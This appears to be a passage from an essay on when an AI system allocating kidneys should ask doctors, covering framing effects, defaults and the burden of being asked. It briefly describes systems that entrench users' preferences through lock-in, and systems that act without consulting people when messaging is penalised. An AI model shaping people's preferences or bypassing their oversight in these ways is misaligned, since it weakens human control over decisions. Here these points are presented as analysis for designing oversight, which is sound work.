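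Asking for reasons gives the system something to check. If a doctor explains that she chose A because a year of life matters more than a year of waiting, she commits herself to a weight above 0.5. She should then prefer a patient who would gain 12 years and has waited 1 over one who would gain 9 and has waited 4. If she doesn't, she probably didn't choose A for the reason she gave. This check is necessary because people can argue fluently for verdicts they never gave, as the experiment with the altered questionnaires showed.

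The system could also treat each decision as binding on later ones, as Williams recommends for indeterminate cases, but the wording of the first form would then influence every later allocation. Carroll and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem, which they call lock-in. A system that optimises for someone's initial preferences can entrench them even after she would have had good reason to change her mind. Asking her again may not help if the system's influence has kept her preferences the same. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right response to a changed preference depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values. So a doctor should be able to release herself from an earlier decision by giving a reason, but not just because she is given a new form.

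A hospital or public body has a better claim than any one doctor to settle open cases about who gets a kidney. A published rule treats similar patients alike, and patients can object to it before it affects them. The people who write the rule are also susceptible to wording, but they can compare several wordings in advance and explain their choice in public. They have to do this before a kidney arrives, because there will be no time to convene a committee afterwards. The argument is weaker for private decisions. If Dora were choosing between two treatments for herself, handing the decision to an institution would take away a choice that belongs to her.

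The system can remove the advantage of whoever writes the form by randomising either the wording or the choice of patient. If it randomises the wording, Dora gives A the kidney half the time in the 10-year case and 85 percent of the time in the 11-year case, and she may believe each time that the decision was hers. An open lottery between the patients makes the odds explicit. But a lottery would be a poor substitute for Clara's judgment, since even a single answer from her is right more often than a coin flip.

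### When some default is unavoidable

Something has to happen to the kidney until somebody decides, and this default matters most in open cases. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that, in its model of choice, a person keeps the default more than half the time if no option is best on every attribute. If a hospital makes B the default and lets doctors override it, B will therefore probably win most contested cases.

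Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, ask which default a policymaker should set without knowing why people stick to it. In their model, a person behaves as if rejecting the default had a cost γ. She rejects it only if

u(best option) − u(default) > γ

Some of this cost may be real, such as the effort of deciding. The rest may come from a mistake, such as inattention. If π is the share that is real, rejecting the default reduces her welfare by πγ.

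Suppose a doctor's values favour giving a kidney to patient A by 0.8 points, but she leaves it with B, the default, because she acts as if overriding the default carried a 1-point penalty. Requiring her to name a patient would change her welfare by 0.8 − π, where π is the part of that penalty she really experiences. If she hadn't looked at the case (π = 0), the requirement raises her welfare by 0.8. If naming a patient really is that distressing for her (π = 1), it lowers her welfare by 0.2. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one applies.

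Goldin and Reck prove that this problem is general. Forcing everyone to choose is the best policy if the real share of the cost is low enough for everyone, and the worst if it is high enough. When the cost is mostly real, the best default is often the one the fewest people reject, provided people's preferences are distributed symmetrically around a common peak and are unrelated to their costs.

In data from an American pension plan, making employees choose a contribution rate was the best policy only if less than 8 percent of the apparent cost was real (about $160 for the median employee). Otherwise, the firm should have set the default that the fewest employees would reject, which was the rate that earned the largest employer match. The case for forcing a choice is even weaker if people choose badly.

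The model fits Clara best because it assumes that everyone has preferences that do not depend on the default. Within Dora's open range, neither patient is the better choice by her values, and forcing her to choose can burden her without producing a better outcome. A published default is therefore preferable unless she wants to decide for herself. For Felix, even the number of people who reject a default is a doubtful guide, because the default may have helped form the preferences that lead people to keep it.

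### The burden of being asked

The simplest version of the game leaves out the burden of answering. If the doctor's time and distress subtract 0.9 points, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.3, and the system does better by acting at once. Benavoli and colleagues find that when sending a message subtracts points, a system that is certain of a person's utilities never asks her, even if she makes no mistakes. They conclude that someone who wants to keep her supervisory role should not penalise the system for sending messages. But a doctor cannot simply choose to remove the strain of deciding between two patients.

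Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of options. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible either. In the kidney case, such a system would send doctors many questions that their values already answer. If A would gain only 8 years, Dora's values settle the choice, and asking her would only add the risk that the wording misleads her.

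Deferring to a person can also shift blame onto them. Suppose the "years" form leads Felix to approve A, and B's family complains. The hospital can point to his signature, although a different form would probably have produced the opposite decision. Felix had little control over what decided his choice, and the people who wrote the form appear nowhere in the record. The hospital should store the exact question with each approval, note whether the system classified the case as open, and make the form's authors answerable for its effect on who gets a kidney.
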